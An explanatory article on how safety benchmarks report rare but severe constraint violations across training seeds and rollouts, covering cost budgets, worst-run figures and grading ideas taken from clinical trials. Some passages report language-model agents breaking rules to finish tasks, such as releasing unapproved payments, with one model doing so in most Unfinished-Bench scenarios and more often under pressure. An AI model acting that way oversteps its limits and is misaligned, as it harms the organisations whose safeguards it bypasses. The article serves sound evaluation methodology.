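# Reporting rare constraint violations across random seeds in safety benchmarks

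## Violations, costs and random seeds in safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing whether an AI system stays within stated limits while it works. In one benchmark, a simulated robot must reach a goal without driving through marked danger zones. In another, a language-model office assistant must clear a queue of payments without releasing one that lacks a second signature. Researchers usually report an average over a few training runs, such as the mean number of unsafe steps per attempt. That average is a poor summary when violations are rare but severe, and a worse one when nearly all of them come from one training run out of ten. Drug trials face a similar problem when a treatment seriously harms a few patients in thousands, and some of the methods for handling it apply here too.

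### Rewards, costs and budgets

Many safety benchmarks come from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A system (the agent) observes the current situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward). Training gradually changes the agent so that its actions bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, which is now nearly always a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to end.

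In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) pointed out that some errors are unacceptable when an agent learns by trial and error, such as a robot injuring people while it explores. They proposed the constrained Markov decision process as a standard formalism, which keeps the reward for doing the task separate from a cost for unsafe steps. They preferred this to subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe, because the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too harsh, and nobody can check the right size before running the training.

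A Markov decision process is the mathematical description of the loop above. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. For an episode of n steps, the episode cost is the sum

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

and, with R for the corresponding sum of rewards, the training problem is to

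maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Here E stands for the expected value, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, and d is the budget.

In Safety Gym, the benchmark suite that Ray and colleagues released, a step costs 1 if the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and their experiments set the budget at 25, so a policy passes if on average no more than 25 of its 1,000 steps are unsafe. The number has stuck. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, used the same limit to compare algorithms on a successor suite, where an agent incurs cost by entering hazard zones, knocking over fragile vases or exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a much faster benchmark, call a policy safe when its episode cost, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, stays below 25. (Not every cost is a plain count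 of steps. In one CRAX task the cost grows with how deep the agent's foot lands in a hazard.)

The budget limits only the average. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well inside a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. They found the same pattern in trained policies. On a navigation task, the algorithm CPO had a mean cost of 19, but the mean cost of its worst tenth of episodes was 139. The mean cost over a stated fraction of the worst episodes is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

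Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list other kinds of constraint. A probabilistic constraint requires the episode cost to stay under the limit with at least a given probability, and others apply at every step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a filter that turns the remaining budget into a limit on the next action, because a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Most researchers use the budget on expected cost, as Tomilin and colleagues note, but a policy can satisfy it while committing a few very bad violations.

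It helps to count severe violations separately from cost. A severe violation is a constraint breach that meets a severity threshold the experimenters set before the runs. The violation rate is the share of evaluation episodes with at least one violation of the stated severity.

### Agents that use tools

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms for evaluating language-model agents. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. The agent is a language model together with a harness, the program that passes it instructions, runs the tools it calls (a shell, a database, an email account) and returns the results. One attempt at a task is a trial, also called a rollout, and corresponds to an episode in reinforcement learning. A grader scores the record of the trial or the final state of the environment.

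Benchmarks for tool-using agents usually set no budget for violations. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations, including a retailer, a hospital system and a university. In each scenario, a user assigns an everyday task and leaves. In the versions that carry a rule, the agent can finish the task completely only by changing a protected item, such as a payment that lacks an approval or another team's running job. The agent either stops short and reports back or breaks the rule. Code determines which by checking the tool logs and the server's final state for any change to the protected item. Each rollout therefore yields a yes or a no, whereas a Safety Gym episode yields a number between 0 and 1,000.

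Code cannot settle every case, since some violations depend on what a message means or whom it affects. The common solution is to use a second language model as a judge. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), code checks whatever it can verify directly, such as tool arguments and changes to files, and a judge model handles the rest. A rollout counts as unsafe if the agent carried out at least one violating action. Actions that the agent only proposed, or that the environment blocked, do not count. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, flags a violation if either the rule check or the judge finds one, and the judge cannot overturn the rule check. The judge can therefore only add violations to the total, so its false alarms inflate the violation rate. When violations are rare, this error can be large relative to the true rate. A judge that wrongly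 flags one harmless rollout in 200 produces an apparent rate of 0.5% even if the agent never commits a violation.

### What a seed fixes

A computer's random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. A training seed fixes the random choices made in training, and each new training seed gives a different trained system even when the code, data and settings stay the same. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a study of small agents that pick up objects in a grid world, the training seed fixed the network's initial weights, the order in which the agent visited its training maps, and the random draws used to pick actions during learning. Rerunning a seed reproduced the final weights bit for bit.

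Changing the seed can have a large effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant margin, and a reader who saw them without labels would have thought they came from two different algorithms.

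A second kind of randomness remains after training, when the weights are fixed. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at the start of every episode, and many policies draw their actions from a probability distribution. *Let's Play Again* (2019) pointed out early, for agents that play Atari games, that repeating the training with several seeds does not show how much one trained agent varies in its final evaluation. To measure that variation, Reveron-Fonseca played each saved network three more times on the same maps with fresh random draws. When each run was scored yes or no on whether it had learned the task, evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation between runs.

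Language-model agents show the same variation without any retraining. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With nothing changed between runs, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst run. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which in theory makes it choose the most likely word every time, did not remove the variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) identifies sources besides the model, including ambiguous tasks, tool errors and delays in the environment. Both works concern success rather than violations, but a violation count from a single pass through the tasks also depends on chance.

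Separating the two kinds of randomness requires repeated measurements of both. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of learned policies on a cheap robot arm, reports that two blocks of ten attempts had to differ by about six successes to be distinguishable from chance. Many apparent differences between seeds are smaller than that. For one policy, SmolVLA, the seeds did differ in whether the arm started moving.

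### One system, or the method that trains it

The two kinds of randomness matter for different kinds of claims. "This robot controller commits a severe violation in fewer than 1% of episodes" is a claim about one finished system. More evaluation episodes provide stronger evidence about it, and the training seed does not matter because the controller already exists. "Training with this algorithm produces controllers that seldom commit severe violations" is a claim about a method, including controllers that nobody has trained yet. Testing it requires new training runs, since even a million more episodes with the same controller would provide very little evidence about the others. Reveron-Fonseca therefore treats the training seed as the unit of analysis and does not count extra maps as extra evidence.

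Papers on reinforcement learning algorithms mostly make claims about methods, while evaluations of language-model agents mostly make claims about finished models. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested 12 open models as released and ran each combination of model, task and condition once. Either kind of claim is legitimate if the evidence matches it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of model training, defends using a single seed for a measurement that barely varies within the one trial. It does not defend using one to claim that a method is stable across runs, because stability is what changes with the seed.

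A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance might have moved it. A 95% interval comes from a method that would catch the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeats of the study, so its meaning depends on what is repeated. Lee and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, broke rules in 64.9% of tasks under ordinary conditions and in 89.7% when the harness added pressure to finish the job. The rise was 24.7 points, with an interval from 17.5 to 32.0. They calculated the interval by resampling their 97 scenarios at random 10,000 times and recomputing the difference each time, so it covers chance variation in which scenarios they wrote, but not the variation that would come from OpenAI training the model again.

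Tomilin and colleagues computed intervals over training seeds instead. The interval's half-width fell from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of their tasks, though, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first runs happened to give similar scores, as they often will when bad runs are rare.

For rare violations, the upper bound of the range matters most. It is the highest violation rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

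### Methods A and B

Suppose a team trains systems with two different methods, using ten seeds per method. It then runs each system for 1,000 evaluation episodes and counts the episodes with a severe violation.

| Method | Episodes with a severe violation, by training run | Total | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 39 | 40 in 10,000 | 0.4% |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 40 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

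A table of each method's overall rate would show no difference between them, and a table of mean costs might not show a problem at all. If each of these episodes carries an extra cost of 100, a method's 40 episodes raise its mean episode cost by 0.4, against a budget of 25. Even in A's worst run, the increase is only 3.9.

Yet the two methods call for different decisions. Every system that B produced commits severe violations, at rates between 0.1% and 0.7%. Picking a better run gains little, so anyone who wants fewer violations has to change the method. Eight of A's ten systems had no severe violations in 1,000 episodes, but one had them in 3.9% of episodes. Testing each of A's systems before use would help a great deal, because a system that fails so often is easy to catch in 1,000 episodes. Skipping the test would be reckless, particularly for a company that installs copies of one trained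 controller in a whole fleet of robots, since every robot would have the same fault if the controller came from the bad run.

The same total also gives less information about A's violation rate than about B's. B's 40 violations are spread over ten training runs, but 39 of A's 40 come from a single run, so A's estimated rate of 0.4% depends almost entirely on one bad system appearing among ten. Another ten seeds might produce no such system, or three. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the estimated rate.

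This problem is worst in studies with few seeds. Ray and colleagues ran three per experiment. There are 120 ways to pick three of A's ten runs, and 84 of them leave out the bad one. So in 70% of cases, three runs of A would have produced at most one severe violation in 3,000 episodes. A would then have looked far safer than B, since any three runs of B give between 6 and 18. In the other 30%, A's rate would have been 1.3% or slightly more, and A would have looked much worse than B.

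Examining one run closely also cannot make up for the missing seeds. The guide's defence of single-seed measurements relies on small variation within the trial, which is reasonable for a claim about that one system. But eight of A's runs showed no variation in severe violations, and none of them indicated that another run would have 39.

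## How published evaluations report violations now

Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually report violations mainly as means over a few seeds, a practice that goes back to Safety Gym. Some recent papers also report results for the worst run or the worst episode, which can change which method looks safe.

### Safety Gym's three measures

Ray and colleagues recorded three numbers for each training run. Two of them describe the policy at the end of training: its mean total reward per episode (the return) and its mean episode cost. The third, the cost rate, covers everything that happened on the way there:

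cost rate = total cost during training ÷ total number of training steps

A cost rate of 0.025, or 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, means that the average training episode just met the budget.

Before Safety Gym, some researchers compared cost curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted every entry into an unsafe state during training. The cost rate is similar to such a count but can be compared between runs of different lengths. However, it doesn't show when costs occurred. A run that alternates between episodes with costs of 0 and 50 has a cost rate of 0.025, the same as a run in which every episode has a cost of 25. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call the alternating run clearly less desirable.

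*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares algorithms across 18 tasks using a normalised violation, which is the excess of a run's final cost over the budget divided by the same excess for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. Any run within the budget scores 0, so a very safe run cannot offset an unsafe one, as it could in an average of raw costs.

The average still doesn't show how violations are spread across runs. TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts a penalty on cost during training, averaged 0.018 over 18 tasks and three seeds (54 runs). The average would be 0.018 if every run went over budget by 1.8% of PPO's excess, but also if 53 runs met the budget and one was almost as unsafe as PPO. These are very different results for anyone who plans to use the algorithm. The paper counts an algorithm as safe if its average violation is zero, give or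 take noise, but its tables report only means, so readers can't tell how large the noise is.

### Safety-Gymnasium

For the successor suite, Ji and colleagues measured costs in separate evaluations after training. Their tables are based on ten evaluation rounds and at least three seeds, but it is unclear from the captions whether each seed had ten rounds or the seeds shared them. If each of three seeds had ten rounds of one episode each, a severe violation that happens in one episode out of 100 would have a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the 30 episodes.

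The tables divide each mean cost by the budget and use colour to show whether it passes. TRPO-Lagrangian passes one button-pressing task with a mean cost of 24.94 and fails a running task with 25.23. The tables contain no standard deviations or intervals, so readers can't tell from them whether a new set of seeds would reverse those results. The accompanying software logs the variance of the cost during training, so this information could have been reported.

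One comparison by Ji and colleagues suggests that such reversals may be common. To check their code, they compared results from their own versions of several algorithms with results from older versions by other programmers. On a simple navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 1.50 times the budget in their version and 0.77 times the budget in OpenAI's, so it fails in one and passes in the other. The cause could be a difference in the code or luck with the seeds, and readers cannot tell which from a table of means.

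Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. According to the paper, every safe algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, where a robot must move forward without going too fast. TRPO-Lagrangian's average over the six single-robot velocity tasks is 24.4, which is within the limit, but its mean cost on the humanoid robot was 59.85, more than twice the limit.

A chart in the same paper sorts episode costs into bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian had more results than CPO in both extreme bands, a difference that two similar means would not reveal. But the chart combines dozens of tasks, and it does not show whether the strongly unsafe results came from a few runs or from all of them.

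### Four designs side by side

Two papers from June 2026 went further. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tracked how often the cost rose above the budget during training. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) evaluated thousands of episodes after training and reported the worst run and the worst violation. The table compares them with the two benchmark papers. These four studies were chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how common each design is.

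| Study | Training runs per method and task | Episodes behind each run's cost | Source of the cost | Spread shown in tables | Worst-case or per-run figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | 3 | 30 or 60 per training batch | Training | None | None |
| Ji and colleagues | 3 or more | 10 evaluation rounds | Fresh evaluation | None | Chart of cost bands, all tasks combined |
| Belouadah and colleagues | 5 | About 2,000 | Last 100 epochs of training | 95% interval | Number of epochs over budget |
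| Yun and colleagues | 10 | 1,000 | Fresh evaluation | 95% interval | Lowest safe share of any run; largest violation |

Other recent designs fall in between. For example, Tomilin and colleagues used 128 evaluation episodes in CRAX, and Tetteh and Fleming reported tail costs.

### CSPO: counting epochs over budget

Lagrangian algorithms raise the penalty on cost while the policy is over the cost limit and lower it afterwards. The penalty reacts late, so the cost tends to swing above and below the limit. CSPO adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit. To avoid overshooting, the size of the correction depends on how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy.

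Showing that this works requires measuring the swings in cost, which the cost rate does not do. Belouadah and colleagues propose three measures. Violation frequency is the share of training epochs whose mean episode cost exceeds the budget, ignoring the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs before the cost returns to the budget. Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it. On the navigation task PointGoal, CSPO averaged 66 violations per run and took about three epochs to recover from each, compared with 112 violations and about seven epochs for PPO-Lagrangian. Of the six algorithms compared, CSPO had the fewest violations on five of the nine tasks.

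A violation here is an epoch whose mean episode cost is above 25, where an epoch is 20,000 steps, or about 20 full episodes. An epoch with one episode at a cost of 400 and 19 at zero has a mean of 20, so it counts as safe. An algorithm that holds its mean cost very close to 25 will exceed the limit in many epochs by chance, even if no single episode is especially bad. Violation frequency is therefore a good measure of how steadily an algorithm keeps to its budget, but it is nearly useless for finding rare severe violations.

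An algorithm called CUP averaged 98 violations per run on PointGoal, with a standard deviation of 109. A count cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that a few of the runs had most of the violations. Reporting the five counts separately would have shown this directly.

They would also have shown how many runs each mean covers. The paper describes five seeds, and the mean of five whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.2. But the table of violation counts gives means of 13.333 and 40.25 for CSPO on two tasks, which would fit three runs and four runs. The caption doesn't explain the difference. If some runs are missing, the means could depend a good deal on which ones.

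Belouadah and colleagues report 95% intervals for the final costs, but they decide whether an algorithm passes from the central estimate alone. PPO-Lagrangian passes a button-pressing task with a cost of 24.1 ± 4.7 and fails on the humanoid with 25.49 ± 0.7, although both intervals include the limit of 25. These costs also come from the last 100 epochs of training, while the policy was still changing, so they describe a series of slightly different policies rather than a single one that somebody could deploy.

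### Ten runs of 1,000 episodes

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL, a method with a mathematical safety guarantee. It first trains a backup policy to steer the robot into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. During the task, the software predicts where the backup policy would take the robot and allows only actions that leave the backup policy able to reach that region safely. If the main policy proposes any other action, the software substitutes the nearest allowed one. The guarantee assumes an accurate model of the robot's motion and a starting point from which the backup policy works.

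In both test tasks, the robot would break a limit if it followed its assigned path exactly. In one, a vehicle is given a weaving path that swings 2.5 metres to each side of a lane, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the other, a drone is given a loop that rises to 3.5 metres, but it must stay under a 3-metre ceiling. An episode counts as safe only if the robot stays within every limit at every step.

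The team trained PS2-RL and seven other methods with the same ten seeds and ran 1,000 episodes with each resulting policy, so each method has 10,000 episodes per task. They reported the share of safe episodes for all runs pooled, as an interquartile mean across runs (the mean after dropping the lowest and highest quarter), and for the worst run. They also reported the largest violation in any episode. The table shows some of the results.

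| Method and task | Safe share, all episodes | Interquartile mean across runs (95% interval) | Safe share, worst run | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, drone | 70.0% | 83.3% (33.3 to 100) | 0% | 2.41 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian, vehicle | 30.0% | 16.7% (0 to 66.7) | 0% | 1.03 m |
| MPS, vehicle | 97.8% | 97.8% (97.5 to 98.2) | 96.8% | 0.67 m |
| SAC with high penalty, drone | 99.9% | 100% (99.9 to 100) | 99.8% | 0.004 m |
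| PS2-RL, both tasks | 100% | 100% (100 to 100) | 100% | 0 m |

CPO and MPS are real counterparts of the invented methods A and B. MPS switches to a recovery policy when the next action looks too risky, and every MPS run was unsafe in roughly 2% or 3% of episodes. CPO was safe in 70% of episodes overall, but its runs seem to have differed widely. Suppose that seven of the ten runs were safe in every episode and three were safe in none. The overall share would be 70.0% and the worst run 0%. Dropping the two lowest and two highest runs would leave five at 100% and one at 0%, with a mean of 83.3%. These match the published figures. Other splits fit too, and only the ten separate results could confirm this one, but either way 70% is a poor description of any single policy.

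The interquartile mean is a risky summary here because it discards the worst runs. For SAC with a high penalty, which subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step, it gives a safety rate of 100% even though some episodes were unsafe. Averaging the size of violations can also hide rare, large ones. The largest violation in each MPS episode averaged 0.004 metres because most episodes had none, but the worst was 0.67 metres.

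A perfect score also needs careful interpretation. PS2-RL's interval runs from 100% to 100% because it reflects only differences between runs, and the runs all had the same score. SAC with a high penalty has the same score and interval on the vehicle task, but it has no safety proof and violated the limit on the drone task. Without a proof, such an interval overstates the certainty that ten runs without violations can provide.

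The team chose which saved version of each policy to test by running ten episodes, too few to reveal a rare violation. In an extra test with three limits, all ten runs shared one backup policy, so the seeds varied only the second stage of training. This leaves out some of the variation in how well the method performs, though the guarantee holds for any backup policy that passes the checks.

### Budgets of 25 and budgets of zero

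Ray and colleagues let each system's designer choose the budget, yet Belouadah and colleagues kept the customary budget of 25 for all nine tasks in their main comparison. Using the same budget makes results easier to compare with earlier papers, but it has little to do with how many unsafe steps would be acceptable for a particular robot.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive cost budgets for serious hazards. They accept them for costs such as battery use, where a little more or less is tolerable. But they argue that no amount is acceptable when a cost stands for hitting a person, and that a budget of 25 turns the definition of safety into a setting to tune. They instead require the probability of ever incurring a cost to be zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero meets this requirement.

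A cost budget of zero is a better target for hazards of that kind, but whenever the measured cost is above zero, its mean is as ambiguous as before. Yun and colleagues gave CPO and SAC-Lagrangian a budget of zero, and each still produced at least one policy that was unsafe in all 1,000 episodes.

### What the compute pays for

Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six tasks to researchers with less compute, because running several seeds on all 18 tasks takes a lot of it. At their training lengths, one seed takes 720 million simulated steps on the full set and 150 million on the smaller one. The compute for three seeds on 18 tasks would therefore be enough for 14 seeds on six. Covering more tasks may be more useful for measuring ordinary performance, but the extra seeds are more useful when violations are concentrated in one run out of ten.

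For a small policy, computing time is a much weaker reason to run few evaluation episodes than to do few training runs. Yun and colleagues trained PS2-RL on the drone task in nearly 13 hours per run on one graphics processor, or about 127 hours for ten runs. The trained policy needs 0.62 milliseconds per decision and makes 106 decisions per episode, so all 10,000 test episodes need about 11 minutes of decision time, plus the time for the simulator.

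### Counts behind agent results

Evaluators of language-model agents usually do not train anything and spend most of their budget on rollouts. In Unfinished-Bench, Lee and colleagues found violation rates for gpt-oss-120b that correspond to 63 of 97 rollouts under ordinary conditions and 87 of 97 under pressure. These counts are more than enough to show that a model often breaks rules under pressure, which was the purpose of the study.

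A sample of 97 rollouts would be far too small for rare violations, because the lowest rate above zero it can produce is 1.0%. A model with a one-in-200 chance of breaking the rule in each scenario would show no violations 61% of the time. Repeated rollouts of each scenario would also distinguish scenarios that always cause a violation from those that do so occasionally, which is impossible when each scenario is run only once.

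Rounding makes small rates even harder to interpret. This is a problem in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, when they give a percentage without the underlying count. A rate reported as 0.0% can be anything below 0.05%, so it could mean no violations in 97 rollouts or four in 10,000. Zero in 97 is weak evidence of safety because the true rate could still be many times higher than 0.05%. Four in 10,000 shows that the model does commit the violation, and a company that runs the model millions of times a day should expect to see it again.

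## Defining and grading violations before the runs start

Evaluators may count four violations in 10,000 episodes or 40, depending partly on how they define a violation. If they choose the definition after seeing the results, they may choose one that favors the method they prefer, even without meaning to. Drug trials have the same problem with side effects, so regulators have written definitions that apply from the first patient onwards.

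### Adverse, serious and severe events

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current international standard for running trials, defines an adverse event as any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant who has received the treatment. The treatment need not have caused it, so a leg broken in a car crash counts. An adverse reaction is narrower, because there must be at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

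An adverse event is serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Doctors can also classify other important events as serious, such as an asthma-like attack that needs intensive treatment at home.

In drug safety reporting, an event's severity is its intensity, while its seriousness depends on its outcome and helps determine whether a company must report it urgently. The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) gives the example of a severe headache, which may have little medical importance. A company has seven days to notify regulators of an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious, unexpected reactions. An event counts as life-threatening only if it put the patient at risk of death at the time, not if it might have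 caused death had it been more severe.

Cancer trials grade severity with the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). The general grades are 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe but not immediately life-threatening), 4 (life-threatening) and 5 (death), and each type of event has its own criteria. Anaemia is grade 1 if haemoglobin is below normal but no lower than 10 grams per decilitre, grade 2 if it is below 10 but no lower than 8, and grade 3 if it is below 8. Two doctors with the same laboratory result will therefore usually assign the same grade. Some events lack certain grades, such as cardiac arrest, which starts at grade 4 because it has no mild form.

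An event's grade does not determine whether it is serious. A haemoglobin level of 7.9 is grade 3, but the event may not be serious if the patient has a transfusion and goes home. A level of 8.5 is only grade 2, but the event is serious if the patient is admitted to hospital because of it.

### Recording events before explaining them

Investigators record events regardless of cause because they often cannot determine the cause from a single case. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the US rule for trials of experimental drugs, describes several kinds of evidence that a drug caused an event. One case may be enough for a rare condition with a strong known link to drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome. But in a trial of elderly heart patients, some would have heart attacks without the drug, so only a higher rate in the treated group can implicate it. That comparison fails if doctors have left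 out the heart attacks they blamed on age.

The background rate can be high. Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials*, cite a trial of paracetamol for back pain in which about 20% of the placebo group reported an adverse event. In a physical therapy trial they also describe, the investigators collected no adverse event data, partly because they considered the treatment low-risk. The trial's flowchart showed 20 deaths. The therapy may not have contributed to them, but nobody can check this without event data.

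Simulations have background rates too. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) tested robots among cylinders that move towards random positions, so a cylinder could hit a robot that is standing still. It is better to log all such collisions and label the causes later than to delete those that don't seem to be the robot's fault, because some may happen when the robot stops in a bad place. Running the same task with a robot that never moves would give a background rate, much as a placebo group does.

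The way investigators look for events also changes the count. In systematic collection, they ask every participant about the same symptoms or take the same measurements, while in spontaneous collection they record whatever participants mention. *How experiences become data* compared a general question with checklists in trials of malaria and HIV drugs. In South Africa, the general question produced 23 adverse events and the checklists another 20. In Tanzania, the general question produced six and the checklists one more. The wording of the question matters too. According to *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey of researchers, some trials asked parents whether their child had had a serious side effect from the drug, which required parents to judge both seriousness and cause.

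In a benchmark, systematic collection means running the same check on every episode of every method. If a researcher watches some videos and notices a robot pinning someone against a wall, that is a spontaneous finding. It belongs in the results but not in a violation rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unwatched. The team can write a check for it and run it on all the saved episodes.

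When events need judgement, trials often use an adjudication committee, a group that classifies each case by written rules. Blinded members do not know which treatment the patient received, so their hopes for the drug cannot influence the classification. Abdel Shaheed and colleagues recommend that the independent board judging whether a treatment caused serious events have an odd number of members to avoid ties. They note that this board often needs to know the treatment, but that the investigators and analysts can stay blinded.

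### Writing the definitions for a benchmark

A benchmark team can start by listing every constraint, including those it expects no system to break. The EQUATOR Network's *Harms*, which explains one item in a checklist for trial reports, calls for investigators to report systematically assessed harms even when the count is zero. A count of zero is informative only if someone looked for the event. The team also specifies what in the log would show a breach of each constraint.

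The next step is to grade the breaches. The usual cost signal doesn't help much because it only records whether a step was unsafe, which Marchesini and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of quantifying risk. The log therefore needs to record the underlying quantities, such as collision speed or payment amount. The thresholds in this table are invented, and a real team would need to base them on injury data or the cost of past mistakes.

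| Grade | Warehouse robot | Payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes within 0.5 m of a person without contact | Tries to release an unapproved payment, but the bank's system blocks it |
| 2 | Touches a person at under 0.1 m/s | Releases an unapproved payment of under £1,000 that the bank can reverse |
| 3 | Touches a person at 0.1 to 0.5 m/s | Releases a larger unapproved payment that the bank can reverse |
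| 4 | Hits a person at over 0.5 m/s | Releases any unapproved payment that the bank cannot reverse |

If the team sets the severity threshold at grade 3, grades 3 and 4 are severe violations. As in CTCAE, some constraints may need only the upper grades. The robot's scale measures intensity, so a gentle nudge that sends someone down a flight of stairs would get grade 2. A separate yes-or-no record of serious outcomes would capture that case. The blocked payment gets grade 1 because the grades reflect what happened, not what might have happened without the block.

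The team then chooses a unit and a denominator, and specifies who or what will grade violations. Code can apply most of the thresholds in the table. Where it can't, two people can grade each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They should work from shuffled logs with method names removed, though a model's writing style may still reveal which method was used.

### Steps, episodes and runs

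Suppose systems C and D each complete 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. C has 100 consecutive unsafe steps in one episode and none in the rest. D has one unsafe step in each of 100 episodes.

| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Mean episode cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 0.1% | 10% |
| Episodes with more than 25 unsafe steps | 0.1% | 0% |

C and D have the same number of unsafe steps, but D has 100 times as many unsafe episodes. If an episode counts as a violation only when it has at least 25 unsafe steps, only C has violations. The right way to count depends on the constraint. If an unsafe step means running a motor too hot, C may have destroyed a motor and D probably did no damage. If it means hitting a person, D has hit someone in 100 episodes, while C may have hit one person and stayed in contact.

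Clinical trials also have to choose between counting participants with at least one event and counting the events themselves, and the EQUATOR Network asks authors to make clear which they are counting. *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting* counted several reports of the same event from one patient as one. A benchmark that counts events needs a rule for when one ends and the next begins. Otherwise, a robot that wobbles on the edge of a hazard zone can have dozens of violations in a few seconds. One option is to require ten safe steps before counting a new event.

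To support claims about a training method, the team also needs to count the training runs with severe violations, because methods A and B have the same violation rate but differ in that count.

The denominator should include only cases in which the violation could have happened. The National Library of Medicine (2021) asks that entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, give the number of participants at risk of each event if it differs from the total. Suppose a payments assistant completes 1,000 rollouts, of which 200 contain an unapproved payment, and it releases two of those payments. The violation rate is 0.2% of all rollouts but 1% of those with an unapproved payment. The first figure would fall if the team added tasks without unapproved payments.

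A malaria trial that the EQUATOR Network uses as an example of good reporting shows how much the method of counting an event can change its reported rate. Women vomited within 30 minutes after 0.3% of courses of one drug. Among women whom staff visited at home over the first three days, 3.2% vomited. Both figures are correct, but they cover different periods, use different denominators and come from different methods of collection.

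### Consecutive unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates long violations from scattered short ones during training. For each episode, they take the longest unbroken streak of unsafe steps, d, and divide it by the episode's length, l. They then take the highest ratio in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, and average over batches:

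EMCC = average over batches of max(d / l).

The name stands for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. The metric is calculated separately for each third of training, and the average can be limited to the highest values, such as the top tenth.

They compared five algorithms on seven tasks, with three seeds each. Four of the tasks, called Circle2D, give the agent more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circular forbidden zone. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest of these tasks, CPO and WCSAC (an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes) had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, equivalent to streaks of 10 and 25 steps.

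EMCC can be misleading on its own. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third, 0.19, because it had learned to go straight through the forbidden zone. Its mean cost was 9, and nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give a ratio of only 0.18. WCSAC's finished policies had a mean cost of 0.01, while CPO's had 8.28, well over the limit. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

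EMCC is also biased against algorithms that collect more episodes per batch. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected at least ten, while the other three collected one. The highest of ten ratios tends to be larger than a single ratio, so EMCC makes CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian look worse for the same behaviour, though CPO still beat WCSAC.

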